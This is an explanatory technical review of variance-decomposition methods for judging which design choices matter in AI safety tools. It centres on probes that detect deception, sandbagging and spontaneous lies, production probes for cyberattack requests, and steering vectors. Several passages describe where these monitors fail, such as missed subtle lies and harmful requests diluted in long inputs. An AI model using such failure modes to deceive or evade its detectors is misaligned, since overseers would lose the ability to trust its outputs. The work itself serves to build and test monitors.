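PED-ANOVA avoids the problem by looking only at good configurations. The analyst chooses two cutoffs, such as the top 10% and the top 1%, and asks which hyperparameters help a configuration in the first group reach the second. The outcome is binary, and a hyperparameter's importance is the variance of its marginal, which is the chance of reaching the second group at each of the hyperparameter's values.

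Suppose half of the runs in the top 10% use data augmentation, but 90% of those in the top 1% do. One in ten runs in the top 10% is also in the top 1%. With augmentation, the chance that a top-10% run is in the top 1% is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 18%, and without it the chance is 2%. Both are 8 percentage points from the 10% average, so the variance due to augmentation is 0.08² = 0.0064. If only 60% of the top 1% used augmentation, the chances would be 12% and 8%, and the variance would be 0.0004, one sixteenth as much.

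The general formula compares how common each value v is in the two groups. With q(v) for its frequency in the top 10% and p(v) for its frequency in the top 1%, the variance is

(0.01 / 0.10)² × Σ q(v) × (p(v) / q(v) − 1)²

The sum is the Pearson divergence, which gives the method its name. For a continuous hyperparameter, the analyst estimates smooth distributions and replaces the sum with an integral.

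Watanabe and colleagues applied both methods to a benchmark of image classifiers with 12 hyperparameters, three of which are shown in the table. Each column divides up the variance due to single hyperparameters and leaves out interactions.

| Hyperparameter | Functional ANOVA, all configurations | PED-ANOVA, reaching the top 10% | PED-ANOVA, from the top 10% to the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation 3 (a choice of network component) | 64.7% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
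| Network width | 1.6% | 60.2% | 9.1% |
| TrivialAugment (data augmentation) | 0.0% | 4.3% | 28.3% |

The options for Operation 3 were spread almost evenly even among the top 1% of networks, so its large share in the first column must have come mostly from differences among worse networks. A team that relied on that column would have studied Operation 3 and ignored augmentation. Width mattered greatly for reaching the top 10%, but most of that group already had the widest setting, so changing it offered little further gain. Width still matters despite its low score in the last column, and Watanabe and colleagues warn against dropping a hyperparameter because of a low score alone.

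PED-ANOVA is also fast, handling 100 million configurations in under a minute. The researchers estimate that functional ANOVA would need more than a week for 100,000. However, PED-ANOVA ignores the size of improvements, so a configuration that barely reaches the top 1% counts as much as the best one. It also requires a lot of computation to measure interactions. Small collections are another problem, because the top 10% of 300 runs is 30 configurations and the top 1% is only three.

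If the runs came from Bayesian optimization, a value may be common among the good runs only because the search tried it often. Watanabe and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the good runs with all the runs in the search, rather than with a uniform distribution. The result then shows what distinguishes good configurations from the others that the search tried.

### Factors that depend on one another

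Some factors exist only at certain levels of another factor. If a team compares logistic regression with a small neural network as its probe, the number of hidden units exists only for the network. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) proves that the original PED-ANOVA gives such a factor some of the importance that belongs to the factor it depends on. The number of hidden units could therefore look important just because networks do better than logistic regression.

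The corrected method compares values only among configurations where the factor has the same set of options, then weights the results by how common those configurations are. In one test, a switch determined whether the outcome was x, between −5 and −2, or y, between 2 and 5. Lower was better, so the best configurations never used y. When Baba and colleagues removed the runs in which a factor was inactive and applied the original method, x and y looked almost equally important. The corrected method gave y an importance close to zero for reaching the best results.

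Optuna, a library for tuning hyperparameters, includes PED-ANOVA, but by default it reports importance only for factors that appear with the same options in every run, so a factor missing from its report may still be important.

Correlated factors cause a different problem, because the variances in functional ANOVA add up to the total only if the factors vary independently. For example, if f = x + y and each input has a variance of 1, independent inputs give a total variance of 2, and each accounts for half. With a correlation of 0.8, the total is 3.6, of which 1.6 comes from x and y moving together. Assigning that 1.6 to either input requires a further assumption. With a correlation of −0.8, the total is 0.4, so each input's own variance is 250% of the total.

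Functional ANOVA normally avoids this by averaging over all combinations with equal weight, regardless of how often the search tried each one. But if a team tried late layers only in large models, the forest has no data on late layers in small models, and the shares depend partly on extrapolation. If some combinations are impossible, such as layer 70 in a model with 24 layers, the averages include configurations that can't exist. The team can redefine the factor, for example as relative depth, or run some of the missing combinations.

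### Checking the surrogate

The shares describe the surrogate's predictions and add up to 100% however poor those predictions are, so even a forest that had learned almost nothing would produce a ranking. Hutter and colleagues note that the predicted marginals will be close to the true ones if the surrogate has a low average error across the whole space. A team can test this by holding out some configurations when fitting the surrogate and comparing its predictions for them with the actual outcomes.

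The test configurations should come from the whole space, because functional ANOVA gives every region equal weight. A forest fitted to the results of Bayesian optimization may predict well near the best settings, where it has most of its data, and badly everywhere else. A few dozen extra runs with randomly chosen settings would reveal this problem.

The number of runs needed depends on the search space. Van Rijn and Hutter used at least 150 runs per dataset for classifiers with up to six hyperparameters. In the image benchmark with 12 hyperparameters, Watanabe and colleagues found that the variance shares from functional ANOVA were still changing after 10,000 runs.

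### Ablation, tunability and Shapley values

A factor with a large variance share can change the outcome, but its current level may already be good. Other methods measure importance relative to a starting configuration. An ablation path goes from a default configuration to a tuned one by changing one factor at a time, and the gain at each step measures the importance of the factor changed. A factor's tunability is the gain from setting it to its best level while the others stay at their defaults.

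The gain from each change along an ablation path depends on the order of the changes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging each factor's gain over all possible orders. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies them to ablation, tunability and variance. In the probe example above, suppose the default uses prompt 1 and the earlier layer, and the new version uses prompt 3 and the later layer.

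| Method | Question | Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA | How much does AUC vary with this factor across all configurations? | 95.7% | 1.4% |
| Ablation, prompt first | How much did each change add on the way to the new version? | +0.23 | −0.02 |
| Ablation, layer first | The same | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Ablation with Shapley values | How much did each change add, averaged over both orders? | +0.20 | +0.01 |
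| Tunability with Shapley values | How much of the best possible gain over the default comes from tuning each factor? | +0.21 | +0.02 |

The later layer helped on one ablation path but not on the other. The tunability figures add up to 0.23 rather than 0.21 because the team did not choose the best configuration, which is prompt 3 with the earlier layer. If the team had started from that configuration, both tunability figures would be zero, but prompt would still account for 95.7% of the variance.

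Variance and tunability can also differ because of the number of options. Wever and colleagues consider two hyperparameters that each add 1 to performance at their one correct value and nothing otherwise. If one has two options and the other has ten, their variances are 0.25 and 0.09. The second looks less important because nine of its ten options are equally bad. If the default sets both wrongly, tuning either one improves performance by 1.

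Shapley values can also divide up variance, by splitting every interaction equally among its factors. For the function 2x + y + 3yz, the shares are 50% for x, 31.25% for y and 18.75% for z. They add up to 100%, and z now gets credit for its interaction with y even though it has no main effect.

In one language model example, ablation attributed most of the improvement over the default to the learning rate. Tunability assigned equal importance to the learning rate and the optimizer's momentum, with a negative interaction between them. The search happened to get its improvement through the learning rate, but tuning momentum could have achieved a similar one. Ablation is therefore more useful for explaining a past result, while tunability is more useful for planning the next search.

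Wever and colleagues also compared the methods by searching over only the two hyperparameters each ranked highest. Searches guided by tunability did best and those guided by functional ANOVA did worst. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the functional ANOVA ranking used only first-order effects, while the Shapley values included interactions. Total Sobol indices would have been a closer match to the Shapley values.

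Calculating tunability exactly requires the best result for every subset of factors, which means 1,024 searches for ten factors. Researchers usually search a surrogate's predictions instead, but the highest prediction is often an overestimate, so the gains may look larger than they are.

All of these methods need runs from the task in question. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (Garouani and Barhrhouj, 2025) tries to predict importance before any runs on that task exist. Its system finds similar datasets in a bank of more than nine million past results, fits surrogates to those results and calculates Shapley values. The terms that functional ANOVA adds include interactions of every order, so the paper's criticism that it assumes an additive model is misleading. A safety team would need its own bank of past probes or steering vectors to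 use the same approach.

The experiments above involve ordinary machine-learning models and optimization programs, not probes, steering vectors or reward models. The safety studies by Li et al. and Zhang et al. used classical ANOVA instead. Zhang et al. had a result for every pairing of challenger and judge, so a surrogate would only have added its own errors.

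## Which choices matter most when training a probe?

The wording of the training prompts seems to matter most, at least for probes that detect deception. Natarajan and colleagues, who also used classical ANOVA, found that wording accounted for about 70% of the variation in AUC on two models. But they trained only logistic regressions on short factual statements. Researchers who changed the architecture or used very different training data have found differences at least as large.

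### How to train an instruction-pair probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of training data for deception probes: contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and responses to simple role-playing scenarios. Natarajan and colleagues built on the contrasting instructions.

In their setup, the responses are roughly 200 true and false statements. Each is paired with both an honest and a deceptive system prompt (an instruction before the conversation). The default honest prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the deceptive one replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive".

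Let h_t be the activation vector at the chosen layer for token t of a response with T tokens. The input to the probe is the average over all but the last five tokens:

x = (1 / (T − 5)) × Σ h_t, for t from 1 to T − 5

Leaving out the end usually hides the word that makes the statement true or false, so the probe can't simply learn to recognize false statements. The researchers scale each dimension of x to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then fit a logistic regression:

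P(deceptive prompt) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

The weights w define a direction in the model's activations, and a penalty on their squared size keeps them small. The researchers test the probe by applying the same formula to responses the model wrote itself, in scenarios such as playing a company spokesperson with a reason to lie. The probe therefore has to generalize from explicit instructions and simple facts to much richer scenarios.

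### The analysis of 2,000 probes

Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of prompts. Sixteen pairs target particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. Another 34 contrast honesty with dishonesty in general, framed in different ways, for example as an identity, a role or an instruction repeated several times. The last seven are controls for behavior that isn't deceptive, such as joking or protecting someone's privacy.

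They also used 12 sets of facts, including comparisons, negations and causal chains, and five rules for selecting tokens, such as taking the first five or all but the last ten. The probes on Gemma 2 9B read layer 20, 25 or 31 of the model's 42 layers. The table shows how much of the variance in AUC each choice explained on Gemma 2 9B and in a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Factor | Options on Gemma | Share on Gemma 2 9B | Share on Llama 3.3 70B |
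|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | up to 57 | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 3 | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 12 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 5 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The prompt's share is far above the 2.8% that a factor with 57 levels and no effect would explain by chance. On Gemma, it is 26 times the layer's share, so the standard deviation between prompts was about five times that between layers. The close agreement between two models of very different sizes is good evidence that the result isn't peculiar to Gemma.

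The choice of model could matter a lot, but the two analyses are separate, so they don't measure its effect. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original probe reached AUCs above 0.96 on data including sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. On their own sandbagging data from Gemma, the default prompts reached an AUC of only 0.518. Both the model and the responses changed, so it isn't clear which caused the drop.

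The 23.6% of the variance left over on Gemma is more than four times the combined shares of layer, facts and token selection. Much of it is likely to be interactions between choices, because training probably adds no random noise. This kind of logistic regression has a single best solution and should give the same probe every time. Some of the leftover variance may also come from the strength of the weight penalty, which the researchers tuned in the same set of runs but didn't include as a factor.

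The paper describes the interaction between prompts and facts as minor and doesn't report the other interactions. If all the leftover variance involved the layer, the layer's total Sobol index would be about 26% instead of 2.7%. That is an extreme case, but the best layer could still depend on the prompt. The paper also tested only three layers from the middle of the network, so its results don't show what happens near the beginning or end.

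*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure for probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. The researchers searched for the five best layers on Llama 3.3 70B, then compared architectures and token rules at those layers. On other models, they kept the same architecture and token rule but chose the layer again. This procedure compares options without decomposing variance, so it doesn't measure the share of variance due to the layer.

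### Uncertainties about the 70.6%

Natarajan and colleagues don't state whether the 2,000 probes included ones trained on the seven control pairs. A probe that learns to recognize jokes will probably be bad at recognizing lies, and including a group of prompts that perform badly would increase the variance between prompts.

As an invented example, suppose the AUCs of the seven controls average 0.15 less than those of the other 50 pairs, and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.05 within each group. Including the controls would raise the variance between prompts from 0.0025 to 0.0049. If prompts accounted for 70.6% of the total variance with the controls included, they would account for about 55% without the controls and would still be the most important factor.

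It is also unclear which data the researchers used to score the probes. The text refers to a validation set, but the figure caption refers to the evaluation datasets. The validation set has only 150 responses, 25 honest and 25 deceptive from each of three datasets. It contains nothing from MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure that supplied five of the ten evaluation datasets. One of its three datasets is also very easy, since the default prompts reach an AUC of 0.984 on the full version.

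An AUC of 0.8 measured on 25 honest and 25 deceptive responses has a standard error of about 0.06. Training more probes doesn't remove this error if they are all tested on the same responses. Some prompts may do better on those responses by chance, and the ANOVA would count that difference as an effect of the prompt.

A full grid of the listed options would have 57 × 12 × 5 × 3 = 10,260 combinations, so the 2,000 probes cover at most about a fifth of it. Still, none of these problems seems large enough to change the conclusion that prompts matter more than layer or token selection within the ranges tested.

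### How much better prompts helped

After the ANOVA, Natarajan and colleagues fixed the layer at 20, used the original facts and all but the last five tokens, and compared prompt pairs on ten evaluation datasets. The default pair had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single pair, which they chose using the validation set, reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset from those based on types of deception raised the mean to 0.797.

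Finding a better general-purpose prompt therefore added only 0.032. The other 0.076 came from matching the prompt to the dataset, which the researchers did after seeing the results. With many prompts to choose from, at least one is likely to beat the default by luck.

The gains also varied greatly. The AUC rose from 0.984 to 0.985 on Convincing Game, where the model tries to persuade a user of something, but from 0.374 to 0.697 on MASK's questions about known facts. An AUC of 0.374 means the default probe usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores alone would have raised the AUC to 0.626, but a team would need labeled examples to know that the scores should be reversed.

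The researchers checked whether the best of the 16 deception prompts did well only by luck. They randomly split each dataset in half, chose the best prompt on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this ten times. The chosen prompt ranked first on the second half 45% of the time (6% by chance) and in the top three 67% of the time (19% by chance). The prompt rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.69.

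The prompts therefore differ in ways that carry over to new examples from the same dataset. However, the correlation was only 0.20 on the MASK dataset where models double down on a lie, so part of the chosen prompt's 0.162 AUC improvement there may well be luck.

The researchers also tested whether a team could choose the prompt in advance. They generated a dataset for each of the 16 types of deception, worded differently from the training prompts. The matching probe ranked in the top three on eight datasets, compared with about three expected by chance, and beat the default on 12. On some datasets, many other probes also did well. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, so the 16 prompts seem to produce fewer than 16 distinct detectors.

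### Training data beyond simple facts

Natarajan and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that their probes detect an intent to deceive, which depends on the prompt, rather than the content of the facts. At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The prompt pair is all that separates the two classes in the training data, so changing it changes what the probe learns to detect, while changing the facts only changes the text in which the same contrast appears. The prompt pair is also part of the training data, and the 2.5% applies only to the choice among 12 similar sets of statements.

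The researchers' results show that training data not included in the ANOVA can matter much more. When they trained probes on 80% of each evaluation dataset and tested them on the remaining 20%, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, far above the mean of 0.797 for the best deception prompts. If the ANOVA had included such data, training data would probably have accounted for a much larger share of the variance. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites a similar case from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies told by language models. A probe trained on the benchmark detected lies on its questions about hazardous knowledge, while one trained on instruction pairs did not.

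A team usually doesn't have labeled examples from the situations it will face, so these scores show what is possible rather than what it should expect. They may also overstate how well a probe detects deception. If the honest and deceptive examples in a dataset differ in some other way, a probe can learn that difference in training and use it to score well on the test examples.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines shortcuts of this kind. The researchers compared eight linear probes from earlier studies; the probes differed mainly in their training data. They tested the probes on 8,916 responses from three models, each answering questions both as a normal assistant and as characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the basic version of the test, the system prompt alone reveals which answers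 are false. The researchers therefore also placed true and false answers after the same character's prompt, and many of the probes failed.

They then built three datasets to find out what the probes had learned. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it, so a probe that detects obedience will get them backward. The other two datasets separate truth from how likely the model is to give an answer and from what a character privately believes. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers that conflicted with instructions. The study compares probes and doesn't estimate how much of the variance each design choice explains, but it suggests that what is in the training data can determine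 what a linear probe detects.

Besides more varied data, limiting a probe to a few principal components, the main directions of variation in the training activations, may help it generalize. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. On three unfamiliar deception datasets, the resulting probes performed nearly as well as those trained directly on the test distribution. Component selection was not one of the four factors in the 2,000-probe experiment.

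### How much synthetic data a probe needs

A second variance decomposition deals with the amount of training data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction. The experiment crossed 14 evaluation datasets with four probed models, four models that wrote the conversations, and a general or detailed writing prompt.

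For each combination, Checkervarty fitted a learning curve that relates AUC to the number of training conversations n:

AUC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets its steepness. The half-gain size m is the number of conversations at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The outcomes in the ANOVA were the logarithm of m and the level U. Removing curves that were almost flat left 383 curves and made the design unbalanced. Each factor's share therefore has two values, one for when the factor enters the analysis first and one for when it enters last.

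| Factor | Share for half-gain size | Share for final level |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation dataset | 42–45% | 27% |
| Model that writes the data | 3–5% | 0% |
| Model being probed | 1–2% | 7–9% |
| General or detailed prompt | 0% | 6% |

The evaluation dataset accounts for a large share of the variance in half-gain size, mostly because datasets differ in what the probe has to detect. The median half-gain size was 22 conversations for detecting either high-stakes situations or harmful replies, but 164 for detecting instruction following. A team usually can't choose an easier thing to detect, so this result helps it plan how much data to generate but doesn't show which setting to improve.

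The small shares could also mislead a team that wanted a higher AUC. The detailed prompt had no effect on the half-gain size, but with 590 conversations it raised the mean AUC for instruction-following by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four writing models. Within that task alone, the writing model accounted for 22–25% of the variance in half-gain size, slightly more than the evaluation dataset did. The pooled analysis hides this because the tasks differ so much.

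Checkervarty attributes the difference to how well one kind of conversation substitutes for another. In all three tasks, a probe needed about 7 to 11 generated conversations of the relevant kind to reach half its improvement. With a mixture of kinds, the median was 8 for high-stakes situations and 18 for harmful replies, but 117 for following instructions. Examples of unjustified refusals, for instance, may do little to help a probe recognize a reply that contradicts its source.

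A team can estimate this before it knows what the deployed model will face. It generates K kinds of conversation, trains a probe on one kind and measures its AUC, T, on the others. The estimated multiplier for the amount of mixed data is

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If the kinds substitute perfectly for one another, T and R are both 1. If a probe trained on one kind does no better than chance on the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For real instruction-following data with six kinds, T was 0.59, so the formula gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The formula was less accurate for generated data, where it gave 3.0 and the measured value was 6.3. Across all the tasks, it came within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 real datasets and 8 of 13 generated ones.

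This may also explain why the choice of facts had so little effect on the instruction-pair probes. If a probe learns the same contrast from comparisons as from negations, switching between them won't change the probe much.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Instruction-pair probes are trained on off-policy data, meaning text that the probed model did not write. They are also trained on a model that was told to deceive, whereas developers often want to catch a model that lies without being told to. The evidence on these two differences is limited and consists entirely of comparisons.

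In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly. Probes trained on instructed deception were worse at detecting spontaneous deception than probes trained on it directly. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, where 1 means identical and 0.01 is chance. The directions clearly overlap, but a team can't assume that a probe trained on one kind will work equally well on the other.

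Using the model's own text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector caught only 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter model. Detectors trained on the model's own responses and detectors trained on a fixed off-policy dataset both failed. The researchers note that the missed lies were subtle, so they don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken.

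### Architecture and long inputs

The 2,000-probe ANOVA could not measure the effect of architecture because every probe was a logistic regression. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares many architectures for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of them on short inputs and tested them on short inputs, very long inputs, conversations, and attempts to evade detection.

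A standard linear probe gives every token a score and averages the scores, so a short harmful request in a long document has little effect on the result. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but thousands of irrelevant tokens can still dilute the request's effect. The selected probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

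| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

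The probes' miss rates differ by only about five percentage points on short attacks, but on long attacks they range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The study doesn't decompose this variance, though its published numbers allow a small illustration using the averaged linear probe, the ordinary attention probe and the ten-token window probe. Across short and long attacks, input length accounts for 43% of the variation in these probes' miss rates, architecture for 31%, and the interaction between the two for 26%. A test with only short attacks could not have shown this interaction.

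Adding long inputs to the training data cut the ordinary attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token window probe did nearly as well when trained only on short inputs. The table doesn't include a ten-token window probe trained on long inputs, so it's unclear whether the window would still help with that data.

No architecture was best on every test, so the ranking also depends on how the researchers combine the errors. They weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because most users are harmless. As a result, the linear probe with the highest moving average has a worse overall score than the one that misses 99.1% of long attacks.

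Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 random seeds and chose the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced test error by a median of 0.003 and a mean of 0.008 across architectures. With typical seeds, the best architecture had an error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for the averaged linear probe. The researchers recommend putting more effort into architecture than into seeds. However, the 0.039 gap is between the best architecture and one of the weaker ones, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish between the best few. Some of the other architectures also varied greatly between seeds.

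### Numerical noise

A probe may also receive slightly different activations after deployment because the model runs with another batch size (the number of inputs processed together) or number format. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested this with 768 probes on three models, using three batch sizes and three formats. The probes classified the sentiment of film reviews or identified spam. Each was trained under one configuration and evaluated on the same test examples under the others. Although the experiments form a grid, the paper reports comparisons rather than the share of variance due to each choice.

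For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. The effect was larger for probes that read model-generated text. By the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts changed, although average accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out.

Most of these changes happened because rounding errors had led the model to generate different words. At the 20th token, the verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged, but in only 0.15% of cases where it seemed to have stayed the same. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a quarter of the responses had a different token by that point when only the batch size changed. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

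Numerical settings therefore seem a low priority for probes that read prompts. For probes that read generated text, a team should keep the settings fixed or count how many individual verdicts change, since a variance decomposition of average accuracy would miss most of the effect. Khatri didn't repeat the training with other seeds, so we have no baseline for judging whether 0.47 points is large. Sentiment and spam are also easier to classify than deception, and more borderline cases would probably mean more changed verdicts.

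## Which choices matter most when steering a model?

The target behavior seems to matter most, but a team usually can't choose it. Some behaviors stay hard to steer even after a long search for good settings. The activations used to build the steering vector, the layer, and the steering strength can also matter a lot, but researchers don't seem to have compared all of these factors in one variance decomposition. The existing decomposition for steering measures how much the vectors differ in direction, not how well they work.

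### From activation differences to a steering vector

Robertson and colleagues studied 20 behaviors, which they call concepts, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviors included sycophancy, hedging and constantly mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. For each one, the model answered all 100 questions under both prompts of all five pairs. For prompt pair p and question q, the difference at a given layer is

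d(p, q) = h⁺(p, q) − h⁻(p, q)

where h⁺ is the activation vector under the prompt that asks for the behavior and h⁻ is the one under the opposite prompt. The steering vector is the mean of the 500 differences:

v = (1/500) × Σ d(p, q)

The researchers steered the model by adding αv, where α is the strength, to the activations at the chosen layer for every token the model generated. They built these vectors from activations averaged over the response, because those worked better. They also recorded activations at the last token of the prompt and used them to decide which layers to try.

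A judge model gave each response two scores from 0 to 100, one for how strongly it expressed the behavior and one for coherence. Utility is the mean of the two scores. A perfectly coherent response that showed none of the behavior would have a utility of 50, so a utility of 55 may be little better than no steering.

### How much the directions vary

The grid of five prompt pairs and 100 questions suits a two-way ANOVA. Robertson and colleagues scaled every difference to a length of 1, leaving only its direction, u(p, q). The sums of squares work as they do for ordinary numbers, but with squared distances between vectors. If ū is the mean of the 500 directions, the total variance is

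(1/500) × Σ ‖u(p, q) − ū‖² = 1 − ‖ū‖²

This is 0 if all the differences point the same way and close to 1 if they nearly cancel out. The table shows how the variance divides up, averaged over all layers and behaviors.

| Share of variance | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 43% | 38% | 46% | 42% |
| Prompt pair | 14% | 18% | 16% | 16% |
| Interaction | 43% | 44% | 38% | 42% |

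The comparison between prompts and questions slightly favors questions, because there are 100 questions and only five prompt pairs. If neither had any effect, questions would still account for about 20% of the variance (99/499) and prompts for about 1%. Omega squared, which corrects for this, is about 31% for questions and 16% for prompts with the interaction as the error term, so questions still matter about twice as much.

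The interaction is harder to interpret because each combination has only one difference vector, so the interaction also includes anything peculiar to a single pair of responses, such as an odd choice of words. It doesn't include ordinary seed noise, because the models always generated the most likely next token and repeating a run should therefore give the same vector.

None of these shares measures steering success, and vectors can point in quite different directions yet work about equally well. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found this on Llama 2 7B in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets using seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same dataset had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no format clearly outperformed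 the others.

The prompts in both steering studies were different ways of asking for the same behavior, while the prompts for the deception probes described different kinds of deception. This may explain why prompts had a larger effect on the probes.

### Acting on each component

Robertson and colleagues tested whether they could use the ANOVA to build better vectors. They chose eight behaviors with a range of question effects and tried three changes on Gemma 3 27B.

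| Change | Mean change in utility |
|---|---|
| Give less weight to prompt pairs with large interactions | +0.1 |
| Drop the prompt pair with the largest interaction | −0.7 |
| Steer along the main direction in which questions differ | −18.8 |

Reweighting the prompts hardly changed the vector, and its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.99. Dropping a prompt pair removed useful information more often than noise.

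For the third change, the researchers averaged the differences for each question, subtracted the overall mean and found the direction in which the 100 results varied most. Subtracting the mean removes most of what the questions share, which is the behavior. The new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the original vector, so its failure to produce the behavior isn't surprising.

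The researchers conclude that no single vector can exploit the question effect. Their explanation is plausible, since one vector can't point in several directions at once, but testing three changes on eight behaviors and one model doesn't prove it. A team could also choose questions closer to those it expects in deployment, or use separate vectors for different kinds of question, but the experiment tested neither option.

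Scaling all the differences to the same length before averaging was a simpler and more useful change, and it didn't depend on the ANOVA. It stops a few very large differences from dominating the vector. On Gemma 3 27B, it improved 12 of the 20 behaviors and reduced none by more than a point. The largest gain was 6.5 points, for the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Granularity

The question effect may still help a team predict which behaviors will be difficult. Robertson and colleagues define a behavior's granularity as

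granularity = mean similarity between differences for the same question / mean similarity between all differences

where similarity is the cosine, and they average the ratio over layers. If the similarity is 0.60 within questions and 0.50 overall, the granularity is 1.2. A high value means that the prompts agree on a direction for each question but that this direction changes from one question to the next. On Gemma 3 27B, granularity ranged from 0.73 for hallucinating to 1.18 for constantly citing books and articles.

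Across the 60 combinations of behavior and model, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best utility found and 0.44 with the number of trials needed to get close to it, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variance in each. Part of the first correlation reflects differences between models, because Gemma 3 27B had both the lowest average granularity and the highest average utility. When calculated within each model from the published best scores, the correlation is about −0.5 for each of the other two models but only −0.17 for Gemma 3 27B. Granularity takes almost no compute to calculate once the activations are stored, so it may be worth checking, but it isn't a good enough reason to abandon a behavior.

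### Searching for a layer and a strength

Researchers often use the same layer for every behavior. Braun and colleagues used layer 13 for all 36 datasets, and *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used layer 15 for 50 behaviors on Llama 3.1 8B. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) took two candidate layers from earlier work and searched mainly over steering strength.

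Steering at a fixed layer can make a usable vector look ineffective. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to make two small models answer "Paris" to prompts whose answer was London. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect on either model, but it worked at a layer chosen by checking where the model's output step could already decode the right answer. Billa's method applies only to single-token answers, so it can't choose a layer for behaviors like sycophancy.

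Robertson and colleagues also found that the best layer depends on the behavior. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer was between 24 and 45 of 80 for every behavior except a professional tone, where it was layer 5. The evidence is weaker on Gemma 3 27B, where the best layer was between 28 and 33 for 15 of the 20 behaviors and exactly 30 for eight of them. The paper doesn't report how much utility a team would lose by using layer 30 for every behavior on Gemma.

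Steering success usually rises and then falls as the vector's strength increases, because a vector that is too weak has no effect and one that is too strong produces repetitive or meaningless text. The useful range also depends on how the vector was built. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that vectors taken from a probe's weights needed roughly 20 times the strength of mean-difference vectors on two of three models. Strength is therefore nested within the construction method unless researchers first put the vectors on a common scale. An experiment that applied the same few strengths to both kinds of vector would confound the effect of the method with that of strength.

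Robertson and colleagues searched over layer and strength using a form of Bayesian optimization, with a budget of 50 trials and nine possible strengths. They repeated each search with three seeds. They then restricted the search to the 15 layers where the differences at the last prompt token had the highest average cosine similarity. On Llama, this cuts the number of combinations from 720 to 135.

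The restriction reduced the average number of trials a search needed to reach 95% of its best utility by about 40%, from 13.7 to 8.2. Each trial took roughly five minutes, so this saved a little under half an hour per behavior. The variation was large, with standard deviations of 10.7 and 8.0 trials. Because each search is measured against its own best result, a restricted search that missed the best layers could also seem fast because its target was lower. This probably isn't a serious problem on average, since the final utility changed by only 0.16 points.

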